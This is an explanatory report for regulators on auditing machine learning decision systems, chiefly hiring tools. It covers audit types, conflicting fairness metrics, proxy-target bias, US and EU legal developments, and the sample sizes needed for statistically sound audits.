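# What regulators need to know to audit deployed machine learning systems

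## What is an audit of a machine learning system?

An audit of a machine learning system is a systematic check against stated criteria that ends in a reported finding. Employers use machine learning to sort job applications, banks to decide on loans, hospitals to pick out patients who need extra care, welfare offices to look for fraud, and online platforms to choose what their users see. Laws already limit many of these decisions. For instance, an employer may not reject applicants because of their race or sex, whether a manager or a computer does the sorting. An audit is one way for a regulator to find out whether a system complies with these laws.

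### From old records to a decision

In machine learning, a program derives rules from past data instead of a programmer writing them out. Suppose an employer gets more applications than its recruiters can read, and a vendor offers to build a screening tool. The vendor collects several thousand old applications and records how each turned out, such as whether the employer hired the person and whether a supervisor rated them well a year later. A training program goes through these records many times, adjusting a long list of numbers (the parameters) until a formula that uses them comes close to reproducing the known outcomes. The formula with its final numbers is the model. If people with five years of warehouse experience did well in the old records, the model comes to count that experience in an applicant's favour, even though nobody wrote a rule to do so. Similarly, if supervisors used to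 mark down people from one part of town, the model can come to count an address there against an applicant.

Once the employer deploys the tool (starts using it on real applications), the model gives each new application a score, say from 0 to 100. Somebody picks a threshold, the lowest score that lets an application through, and a recruiter usually reads the applications that pass and chooses whom to interview.

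Suppose 1,000 people apply, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. The groups might be men and women, or two ethnic groups. With the threshold at 70, the tool passes 300 people from group A and 140 from group B. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the system selects, so the rates are 50% for group A and 35% for group B. The recruiter reads the 440 remaining applications and invites 110 people to interview, 66 from group A and 44 from group B.

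### The model, the tool and the whole process

An auditor who examines only the tool finds a gap of 15 percentage points between the groups, while one who examines the whole process, from application to interview, finds none. The recruiter invited 66 of the 600 applicants from group A and 44 of the 400 from group B, which is 11% of each. This recruiter happened to invite a larger share of the group B applicants who passed the tool, but another could have widened the gap. The equal interview rates don't remove the gap in the tool's results, since the tool rejected 260 people from group B before the recruiter could consider them.

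The model by itself has no selection rate, because selection depends on the threshold. With the threshold lowered to 60, the same model might let through 70% of group A and 65% of group B. An auditor can check the model alone by testing, for example, whether a score of 70 goes with the same chance of doing the job well in both groups. The tool also has parts besides the model, such as the program that reads text from uploaded CVs. If that program garbles foreign qualifications, the people who hold them get low scores even though the model is sound.

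Responsibility is divided in a similar way. The vendor trains the model, while the employer employs the recruiter and may set the threshold, so an audit commissioned by the vendor may cover none of its customers' choices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system from one component. The paper is about the most advanced general-purpose models, but auditors can easily make the same mistake with a hiring tool.

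Researchers categorise audits in slightly different ways. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, separates audits of the model, of the application that a company builds on it, and of how an organisation governs the system. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviews 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022. It groups audits of models and products together, because auditors use much the same methods on both, and keeps audits of datasets separate. Some of the studies it covers went well beyond the software. In one, researchers held workshops with front-line staff and families to learn how child welfare algorithms had affected them, which testing the algorithms' scores would not have revealed.

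### What counts as an audit

The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and judges how far it meets the audit criteria. An audit criterion is a condition the system must meet to pass, worded precisely enough to test. "The tool must be fair" is too vague, but "Group B's selection rate must be at least 80% of group A's" is testable. The screening tool fails this criterion because it selects 35% of group B and 50% of group A, a ratio of 70%. The metric is the number the auditor computes to judge whether the system meets the criterion, in this case the ratio of the two selection rates. An auditor using a different metric could reach a different verdict on the same tool.

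There is less agreement about how much access an auditor needs. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves the word "audit" for checks in which the auditor has formal access to the system and reaches a definite result, such as pass or fail. This definition excludes impact assessments, in which an organisation typically sets out for itself what harm its system might do. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist and co-author of a book on the subject, takes nearly the opposite view in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026). For Metaxa, an AI auditor works out what a system does by probing it from outside, without access to its internals and usually without the owner's cooperation. This approach is modelled on the work of social scientists who, from the 1960s, tested whether American employers and lenders were obeying new civil rights laws.

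Metaxa's early example is SABRE, a booking system that American Airlines developed in 1960 and that travel agents used to find flights. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from its search results, and they compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983. The president of American Airlines replied, in effect, that the system naturally favoured his company because that was why they had built it. The board eventually banned "display bias" in such systems. SABRE contained no trained model, but the rivals' work had what an audit needs: an expectation, evidence and a finding that somebody with power could act on.

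A broad definition of "audit" is more useful to a regulator, who will see the word applied to both companies' self-assessments and outside reviews. But that breadth can make a legal requirement ambiguous. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that a law that refers to an "audit" may mean either a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data.

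### Who does the auditing

Internal auditors work for the organisation that builds or uses the system, so they know it well and can see nearly everything. Birhane and colleagues count their work as an audit only if they are separate enough from the team that built the system. Diakopoulos would call a product team's check of its own product an "evaluation" or "assurance". Outsiders seldom learn the results (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*), so they have little reason to trust them.

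A hired auditor is an outside firm that the organisation chooses and pays. The contract's terms matter a good deal, as two audits of hiring tools show (Bogen, 2025, in *Assessing AI*). HireVue retained the audit firm ORCAA to examine its assessments based on video interviews. HireVue published the report, but readers had to accept a legal agreement to see it, and the report did not state how much the company had influenced the wording. Another hiring company, pymetrics, worked with academic researchers, who made their contract, audit protocol and budget public. Pymetrics paid their university through a research grant before the results were in, and the contract barred the company from editing the findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement as a conflict of interest.

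Outside investigators are regulators, public audit offices, researchers or journalists whom the audited organisation did not hire. The organisation has the least chance to shape what they report. But without legal powers, they can often test only the public version of a system and may not notice when the owner changes it.

These auditors are easy to tell apart, but sources name them inconsistently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls a firm hired by the organisation "external" and reserves "third-party" for people the organisation did not hire. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls the hired firm "second-party". In ISO's usage, a second-party audit is mainly a customer's audit of its supplier, such as an employer inspecting its software vendor, and a firm that a company pays to certify it is a "third party".

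| | The organisation's own staff | A firm it hires | Outside investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and Alur | internal | external | third-party |
| Birhane and colleagues | internal | internal | external |
| Verma and colleagues | internal | external | external |
| *Addressing the regulatory gap* | first-party | second-party | third-party |
| ISO | first party | third party, if it certifies | third party, if a regulator |

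Laws that require an "independent" audit may still let the audited company hire the auditor. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo a yearly audit by an independent organisation, which the platform normally hires. Birhane and colleagues classify these auditors as internal, while *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) classifies them as external. New York City's Local Law 144 requires hiring tools to be audited by an "independent auditor", meaning one with no part in developing or using the tool and no financial interest in the company. An employer can still hire and pay such an auditor. A reader who sees "independent third-party audit" in a statute or press release therefore still needs to find out who chose the auditor and who paid.

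### Before, after and during use

An audit before deployment can catch problems before they cause harm. The auditor of the screening tool might run last year's applications through it, or test it on invented pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. Neither test can show who will apply next year or how the recruiter will use the results. Researchers and journalists rarely get access at this stage, because they need an invitation or a legal right to it.

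An audit of past decisions uses records, such as the 1,000 applications above. It can show how the tool and the recruiter treated real people, but only after the rejections have gone out. Continuous monitoring measures the system at short intervals while it runs, for example by recomputing both groups' selection rates every month and investigating when the gap between them grows. These methods can be combined. Cen and Alur note that an auditor can also test a system already in use with made-up cases, to see how it would behave in conditions that have not yet come up.

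Laws differ on when a system must be checked. Local Law 144 requires an audit before an employer first uses a tool and every year after that. The EU's AI Act requires checks on high-risk systems, including hiring tools, before sale and after any substantial modification. Some harms escape all of these checks. If a tool slowly discourages group B from applying, the selection rates among those who do apply may look fine for years.

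### Cars and company accounts

People who write about AI audits often borrow from older industries. Cen and Alur use the American car industry, where outside checks serve three purposes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration enforces safety standards, the Environmental Protection Agency can check the fuel economy figures manufacturers must disclose, and outside testers examine the claims manufacturers make to win customers. An audit of the screening tool can likewise check whether it breaks discrimination law, whether the figures the vendor discloses are right, and whether it picks good workers as the vendor claims.

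Financial auditing is a closer match in some ways, because a private firm examines confidential records and publishes a conclusion that strangers rely on. But it has supports that AI auditing mostly lacks. Metaxa points out that companies must give financial auditors their data. The auditors also answer to supervisors, such as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States. Even so, the public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, which is more than financial auditors promise to show. Brundage and colleagues call this the expectations gap and list it as one of the warnings for AI.

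Neither comparison accounts for how a machine learning system can change after its audit. A car sold in October is the same, in the respects that matter, as the one that passed its crash test in March, but the screening tool may be different by then. The vendor may have retrained the model on newer records, or the employer may have moved the threshold. Even if neither has changed anything, a different pool of applicants can produce different selection rates. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about a frontier system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend that every audit state the conditions under which its conclusions hold.

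The other weak point is the lack of settled standards. AI auditing is new, and Verma and colleagues find that it lacks the established tools, metrics and procedures of auditing in finance or health care. A crash tester knows the speed, the barrier and the pass mark in advance, but two competent auditors of the same screening tool could choose different metrics, examine different applicants and reach opposite findings without breaking a rule.

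### What decides how much an audit can establish

Suppose a vendor announces that an audit found no bias in its screening tool. What a regulator can conclude from this depends on the metric, the evidence, the auditor's access and who the auditor was. The audit may have measured the gap in selection rates or how accurately the scores predict performance, and a tool can do well on one and badly on the other. The sample may also have been small. With only 20 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 35% would mean ten people against seven, a difference that chance could easily produce. An auditor who could only submit test applications and read the scores would not have seen the supervisors' ratings that went into the training records. Finally, a firm that hopes for another contract next year has a reason to be lenient that a labour inspector does not.

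## How is a social goal turned into a number an audit can check?

An auditor cannot test a screening tool for "no discrimination" until somebody decides which outcome to measure, which groups to compare, whom to count, what exactly to audit, and how big a gap counts as failure. Changing any one of these decisions can reverse the finding.

### The choices behind a metric

An auditor of a hiring tool can measure who passes the tool's threshold, who gets an interview or who gets the job, and a gap between groups at one stage may disappear by the next. The auditor can also count mistakes, such as good applicants the tool rejected. The meaning of a selection rate depends on whether people want to be selected. Applicants want a hiring tool to select them, but a welfare office's fraud model selects people for investigation, so the group with the highest selection rate is the worst off.

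The choice of groups can hide a gap. Suppose 100 Black men, 100 white men, 100 Black women and 100 white women apply, and the tool selects 60 of the Black men, 40 of the white men, 40 of the Black women and 60 of the white women. The tool has selected half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black applicants and half of the white applicants. An auditor who compares the sexes and then the races finds no gap, although Black women are selected at two-thirds the rate of white women.

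The result also depends on who counts as an applicant. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 people in group A (50%) and 350 of 1,000 in group B (35%). The employer points out that 100 people in group A and 300 in group B lacked the driving licence the advertisement asked for, and that none of them was selected. Without them, the rates are 500 out of 900 (56%) and 350 out of 700 (50%), so the gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to about 6. Whether the auditor should exclude these people depends on whether the job really needs a licence, which the auditor can't determine from statistics.

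An auditor may have to choose whether to examine the tool or the whole hiring process, and whether to examine one employer or all of a vendor's customers together. Pooling customers can hide gaps between groups. Suppose the tool selects 50% of group A and 35% of group B under one customer's settings, and the reverse under another's. If the two customers have the same number and mix of applicants, the pooled figures show no gap.

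The last step is to set a pass mark. The best-known one is the four-fifths rule, from the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. The agencies generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. In the licence example, the tool fails with a ratio of 0.70 if the auditor counts everyone, but passes with 0.90 if the auditor counts only licence holders.

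An impact ratio can mislead when selection rates are very high or very low. A tool that passes 98% of group A and 90% of group B has a ratio of 0.92, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, yet it rejects people from group B five times as often. Selection rates of 2% and 1.5% give a ratio of 0.75, which fails the rule even though the difference is only half a percentage point. With few applicants, either result could also be due to chance.

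### One tool, three verdicts

Now suppose the auditor knows which applicants are qualified, meaning they would do the job well. Auditors rarely know this. Each group has 1,000 applicants, with 500 qualified in group A and 250 in group B. In both groups, the tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 250 |
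| Qualified applicants selected | 400 | 200 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 100 | 150 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% |
| Share of qualified people rejected | 20% | 20% |
| Share of unqualified people selected | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 57% |

The impact ratio is 35 divided by 50, or 0.70, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule.

The tool passes a test of equal error rates because, in every group, it wrongly rejects 20% of qualified people and wrongly selects 20% of unqualified people.

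The tool fails a test of equal precision. Precision is the share of selected people who are qualified, and it is 400 of 500 in group A but only 200 of 350 in group B. A recruiter who notices this may start to trust the tool less when it recommends someone from group B.

Applicants, employers and regulators have reason to weigh these verdicts differently. A qualified applicant has most reason to care about the error rates, since they give the chance of an unfair rejection. The employer cares about precision because it has to interview everyone the system selects. A regulator who wants to know whether group B is getting access to jobs will start with selection rates.

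The vendor will object that selection rates ignore qualifications. Gupta (2025), in *Regulatory Policies on Ethics Evaluations for Large-Scale AI Systems*, makes this objection to New York City's Local Law 144, under which employers publish selection figures by race and sex. The figures don't show whether anyone controlled for differences between candidates, such as education. The objection is statistically fair, but controlling for education can also hide the disparity the law is meant to address. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, an employer required a high school diploma for its better jobs, and fewer Black applicants had one. An auditor who compared only applicants with diplomas would have found little wrong. The US Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1971, and JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the doctrine of disparate impact to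 that ruling. Under this doctrine, a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately excludes a group can be illegal whatever the employer intended.

Another reason hiring audits so often use the impact ratio is that employers know whom they selected but seldom learn how the people they rejected would have performed in the job. They therefore can't fill in the rows of the table that depend on who was qualified.

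### Why the tests conflict

In the example, the tool's selection rate in any group is 20% plus 60% of the share who are qualified, which gives 50% for group A and 35% for group B. The selection rates have to differ when the error rates are equal and the groups have different shares of qualified members, so the gap does not mean the tool is badly made. Improving the tool while keeping the error rates equal widens the gap. A perfect tool would select all the qualified people and nobody else, which is 50% of group A and 25% of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.50.

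Closing the precision gap doesn't help either. To reach 80% precision in group B while still selecting 200 qualified people, the tool would have to select only 50 unqualified people instead of 150. It would then select 7% of the unqualified people in group B and 20% in group A, so the error rates would no longer be equal. The selection rate in group B would fall to 25%, and the impact ratio to 0.50.

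Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that this conflict is general. The paper is about tools that estimate whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica had reported that one such tool, COMPAS, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. The company behind it answered that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both could be right, because precision and the two error rates obey a fixed relation. With p as the share of a group who are qualified (or who reoffend):

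share of unqualified selected = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × share of qualified selected

If two groups have different values of p, and the tool has the same precision and selects the same share of qualified people in both, the left-hand side must differ between them. The exceptions are tools that select no unqualified people or no qualified people.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a companion result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. Their first condition is calibration, which means, for example, that 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 are qualified. The other two conditions are that qualified people have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that unqualified people have the same average score, y, in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its share of qualified people. For group A this gives 0.5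 = 0.5x + 0.5y, and for group B it gives 0.25 = 0.25x + 0.75y. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. No real tool predicts perfectly, so none can meet all three conditions unless the groups have the same share of qualified people.

These theorems concern exact equality, so they don't make fairness testing hopeless, though they are sometimes quoted as if they did. The criteria conflict less when the groups are more alike. If 45% of group B were qualified instead of 25%, the same tool would have an impact ratio of 0.94 and precision of 80% and 77% for the two groups, and a regulator with sensible tolerances could pass it on every criterion. When the groups differ widely, someone has to choose which inequality to accept. A law that only requires a tool to be "unbiased" leaves that choice to whoever writes the audit plan.

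### The health care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

The calculations so far all assume that we know who is qualified. In practice, that information comes from a record, such as a supervisor's rating, which may be a poor measure of what the law or the public cares about. The standard example comes from a 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues.

The researchers examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to identify patients who should receive additional care. *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* puts the number of people whose care it influenced at over 70 million. The researchers had the scores, medical records and costs of one hospital's patients, so they could compare Black and white patients with the same score. The scores predicted future costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients were sicker than white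 patients with the same score. At the score that led to automatic referral for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

The developer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs, presumably because cost data were easy to get and sicker people tend to cost more. But Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) explain in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that less money had historically been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

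The manufacturer later repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined cost with measures of health, and the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the *Science* study limited its findings to a single algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the result should not be generalised to every such product. The same mechanism could still arise wherever spending is used as a proxy for need.

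An auditor who had accepted the developer's target would probably have passed this algorithm. The usual tests compare predictions with actual outcomes, which here would have been the bills. A test that uses the target as its standard can't show that the target is wrong.

The hiring tool could have the same fault. Suppose supervisors underrated people from group B, and 150 of the 750 recorded as unqualified would in fact have done the job well. The tool treats them like the rest of the 750 and selects 20%, or 30 people. Group B then has 400 qualified applicants, and the tool selects 230 of them. It turns away 43% of the qualified applicants in group B, against 20% in group A, while the auditor's table still shows equal error rates. The impact ratio is 0.70 either way because it doesn't use the ratings, which is an advantage of this crude metric.

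To catch a bad target, an auditor has to ask whether it represents the social goal. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls the problem "label bias" and has reviewers of hospital models check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs or outcomes. Charlotte Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she asks whether a hiring screen measures what the job requires. Ragnedda and Ruiu would have every audit record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, and why the proxies represent the social goal. Without that record, they warn, a political choice can return to the public "with the authority of an audit", which they call bias laundering.

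Much of the technical literature assumes that someone has already decided what audits should test for. Cen and Alur, for instance, assume this so that they can concentrate on access. That is reasonable for a paper about access, but a regulator who does the same needs to make sure that somebody has examined that choice.

### Fixed pass marks and the people who aim for them

Once a regulator publishes a metric and a pass mark, vendors will design their systems to meet them. Sometimes that is what the regulator wants. If a vendor drops a needless requirement that kept out members of group B, and the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.82, the rule has worked.

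But the tool in the example could also reach 0.80 by rejecting 63 more people from group A. The rates would be 43.7% and 35%, and nobody in group B would be better off. Or it could admit 50 of the people it had rejected from group B, chosen at random. Only about four of them would be qualified, since only 50 of the 650 rejected people are. Since 1991, US law has barred employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex, so a vendor could not openly do either. It could still adjust the model's inputs and weights until the ratio reached 0.80. The employer could also leave the tool unchanged and redefine the applicant pool, as with the driving licences.

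A regulator who collects results from many employers could check how their impact ratios are distributed. If many fall between 0.80 and 0.82 and hardly any between 0.78 and 0.80, tuning or selective reporting is a likely explanation. Asking for a second metric, such as precision, also helps, because adding group B candidates at random would raise the impact ratio but lower precision from 57% to 51%.

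The alternative is to let auditors choose metrics for each case, and there are good reasons to do so. A wrongly rejected job application, a missed illness and an unfounded fraud investigation are different harms, and one number is unlikely to suit them all. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, describe concerns about bias as highly contextual and doubt that universal procedures can capture them.

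However, a company that can choose its own audit metrics can nearly always find one it passes. The vendor above would truthfully report equal error rates for both groups and leave out the rest. Fixed metrics prevent this. They also let a regulator compare one employer with another, or this year with last year. Penalties become easier to impose, because a company can know beforehand what counts as a violation.

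The two positions conflict less if the regulator fixes what companies must report but is more flexible about what counts as failure. Anyone can compute all three metrics from the counts in the table above. Reporting these counts would stop a company from publishing only its best number, though it would not reveal a bad target. Regulators who want automatic penalties would still need a pass mark, and would have to accept that companies will do some tuning to meet it.

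### Comparing a model with the models that could have replaced it

US discrimination law uses a different kind of criterion. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* sets out the three steps of a disparate impact case. The person suing must first show that a particular practice has a disparate effect. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less disparate impact, which lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative.

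For a machine learning system, the alternative can be another model. Training involves many arbitrary decisions, such as which inputs to use and what random numbers to start from, and developers often end up with many models that are about equally accurate overall but treat groups differently. The tool in the example selects 850 people, of whom 600 are qualified. Suppose the vendor could have built a model with the same totals that takes 470 people from group A (380 qualified) and 380 from group B (220 qualified). The employer would get a shortlist of the same size and quality, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.81.

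Judging a tool this way is attractive because it takes account of what is achievable. A vendor can't defend an avoidable gap by pointing to differences between the groups, so a tool with a ratio of 0.85 could fail if an equally good model would have reached 0.95. A vendor also doesn't fail just for missing a round number if nobody knows how to reduce its gap.

It still requires choosing a metric. The replacement model rejects 24% of qualified people in group A and 12% in group B, so someone who cares about equal error rates would call it worse. "Equally effective" also needs a definition that settles whether a replacement that found 590 qualified people instead of 600 would be close enough. A vendor that tries 500 models may pick one that looks better only on the data used to compare them.

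To apply the criterion, an auditor also needs records of the vendor's search for alternatives, or else the data and computing power to carry out a search, because testing the final model shows nothing about the models the vendor discarded or never tried. An applicant who sues an employer usually has neither, so it matters who bears the burden of finding the alternative.

### Who chooses in the United States

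The US Congress added disparate impact to Title VII, the employment part of federal civil rights law, in 1991. The four-fifths rule is in the Uniform Guidelines, not the statute. Agencies can withdraw those guidelines, and the current administration is doing so.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the order applies to all statutes and regulations that impose disparate impact liability, including those outside hiring, and directs the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that use the same standard. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money.

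On June 9, 2026, the department went further and declared the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional, on the grounds that they push employers towards racial discrimination to equalise outcomes. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* summarises the new tests. An employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. People who sue must prove that the specific practice caused the unequal outcomes and identify an equally effective alternative that would reduce them. On this reading, every claim must include an alternative, whereas in the three-step version the alternative matters only after the employer has proved its defence.

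Former leaders of the equal employment agencies have disputed the opinion. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40 Year Old Guidance* reports their argument that the Supreme Court has long treated Title VII's bans on intentional discrimination and disparate impact as compatible. They add that the department relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the opinion neither amends Title VII nor binds the courts, so it doesn't settle the matter.

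The EEOC is moving to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency planned to do this in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, and to deal with the record-keeping rules separately. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* says the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations but kept the requirement that employment practices relate to the job.

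Disparate impact is still unlawful. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce Title VII, the National Law Review notes, and employers must still prove business necessity under the statute. Some states and cities are also adding their own requirements, including bias audits. But employers lose an officially approved method for showing that a test is valid. Auditors can still compute impact ratios and compare them with 0.8, but regulators who want that number to have legal force will increasingly have to write it into a rule instead of relying on a federal standard.

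### Who chooses in the European Union

The EU's AI Act contains no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to look for and reduce certain biases in their data. The data must also be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible (quoted in Davenport, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). The Act leaves it to technical standards to specify what counts as sufficiently representative and which measure of bias a developer should use.

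The European Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the Commission has accepted for this purpose, is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The people who write the standards therefore have considerable power over what an audit will measure. Davis and Schmidt argue that the legislature has in effect outsourced difficult questions of value to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. They see a risk that the standards will be too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive to fit the variety of systems and social values. In January 2025 the Commission told the two bodies to gather expertise in fundamental rights, which suggests that it shared some of the concern.

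The standard on bias, prEN 18283, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, is still a draft, as the "pr" indicates, so a developer cannot yet rely on it for the presumption. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February 2026 that the drafters were still revising the text after a three-day workshop in Delft. They aimed to send it to the Commission by June 15, before the public enquiry, when national members comment and vote. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project page of the German standards institute DIN, gives November 2026 as the date of the draft, though this may be a planned date.

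The draft could move quickly from here because CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards may skip the final formal vote if the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version. But the enquiry may not go well. A sister draft on quality management drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough support in the enquiry that closed in January 2026. Time pressure has eased, since the EU has agreed to postpone the relevant high-risk requirements while the standards are completed. The European Ombudsman has also opened an inquiry into how openly the Commission handles the adoption of AI standards (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). Drafts under development are confidential, so people outside the committees can't easily see which metrics are being considered.

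ETUC describes the standard's published scope as covering bias that a system's developer and user did not intend, in line with their own specifications. DIN says more loosely that the standard "includes" such bias, which leaves room for other kinds. The difference could matter in a case like the health care algorithm, whose developer specified a model that predicts cost. The model predicted cost well for both groups, so auditors would have nothing to report if they may look only for departures from the specification.

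## How much evidence does an audit need?

An auditor can reach the wrong verdict even when the metric and the pass mark are settled. A tool's selection rates depend partly on who happens to apply, so in a small sample an unlawful tool can pass and a lawful one can fail. The auditor may also not know which group many of the applicants belong to. Collecting more records makes the selection rates less subject to chance, but often does nothing about the missing group data.

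### Starting from a presumption

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether data contradict a starting assumption. They write f for the system and g(f) for how far it exceeds the legal limit, so the system complies when g(f) ≤ 0. Under the four-fifths rule, g(f) is 0.8 minus the impact ratio. A tool with a ratio of 0.70 has g(f) = 0.10 and breaks the rule, while one with a ratio of 0.90 has g(f) = −0.10 and complies. Other criteria fit the same form. If a law let selection rates differ by at most 5 percentage points, g(f) would be the gap minus 5 points.

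The auditor can't observe g(f) directly. Last year's records show exactly how the tool treated last year's applicants, but they are only a sample of the people it might be used on, and a regulator usually wants to know whether the tool would keep treating people that way. The auditor therefore starts from an assumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the data would be very unlikely if it were true. Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, and the evidence needed to overturn it to the burden of proof. The auditor also has to choose a tolerance, which is how often the test may reject a null hypothesis that is true. A common choice is 5%.

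If an auditor presumes that an employer's tool complies, the tool passes even when the employer hands over no records. Providing records could overturn that result but can't improve it, so the employer has reason to disclose as little as the law allows. According to Cen and Alur, New York City's Local Law 144 creates this incentive if auditors read it as presuming compliance, because it doesn't say how long a period the records must cover.

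Presuming non-compliance reverses the incentive, because the tool fails the audit unless the evidence shows that it complies. An employer who believes the tool is lawful therefore wants the auditor to have plenty of records. But an employer with a lawful tool and few applicants may have no way to prove it. Cen and Alur suggest moving the burden of proof to the company where the auditor could not realistically meet it, rather than applying one presumption everywhere.

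A law can leave the choice of null hypothesis open by accident. New York's rules require auditors to use records of real applicants, and allow other data, such as invented applications, only if there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit. A result is statistically significant when it rejects the null hypothesis, but the rules don't specify one. If the null hypothesis is that the tool complies, only an audit that finds a violation can be significant, and an employer with a lawful tool could supply records for years without ever having enough. If the null hypothesis is that the tool doesn't comply, only an audit that clears it can be significant. The drafters may have meant only that there should be enough data to find a violation if there is one. That requirement is sensible, but to apply it an auditor needs to know how large a violation the test should be able to find.

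### How many applicants are enough?

For example, a screening tool might have true selection rates of 50% for group A and 35% for group B, which is an impact ratio of 0.70. The auditor presumes compliance and uses a tolerance of 5%. The auditor can test group B's selection rate minus 0.8 times group A's, because this difference is negative exactly when the impact ratio is below 0.8. Its true value here is 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05.

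The auditor's estimate of this quantity varies by chance. With n applicants in each group, its standard error (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) is

√[(0.35 × 0.65 + 0.8² × 0.50 × 0.50)/n] = √(0.3875/n)

To reject the presumption at the 5% level, the auditor needs an estimate at least 1.645 standard errors below zero. For the test to have 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% probability of detecting a violation of a given size when there is one, the true value has to lie another 0.84 standard errors lower. So 0.05 has to equal about 2.49 standard errors, which requires n = 2.49² × 0.3875/0.05², or about 960 applicants in each group.

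Few employers get nearly 2,000 applicants for one kind of job. With 50 applicants in each group, the test detects this violation about one time in seven. If the tool selected 25 of the 50 people in group A, the auditor could report a violation only if the tool selected 13 or fewer of the 50 in group B, a ratio of 0.52 or lower.

Suppose another employer's tool has true rates of 50% and 45%. Its ratio of 0.90 is well within the law. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, this employer needs about 1,010 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of proving that the ratio is above 0.8.

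| Applicants in each group | Chance of proving a violation (true rates 50% and 35%) | Chance of proving compliance (true rates 50% and 45%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14% | 14% |
| 200 | 31% | 30% |
| 500 | 56% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 97% | 97% |

In the top row, the audit's result depends almost entirely on what the auditor presumes. An auditor who presumes compliance passes the unlawful tool six times out of seven, and one who presumes noncompliance fails the lawful tool just as often.

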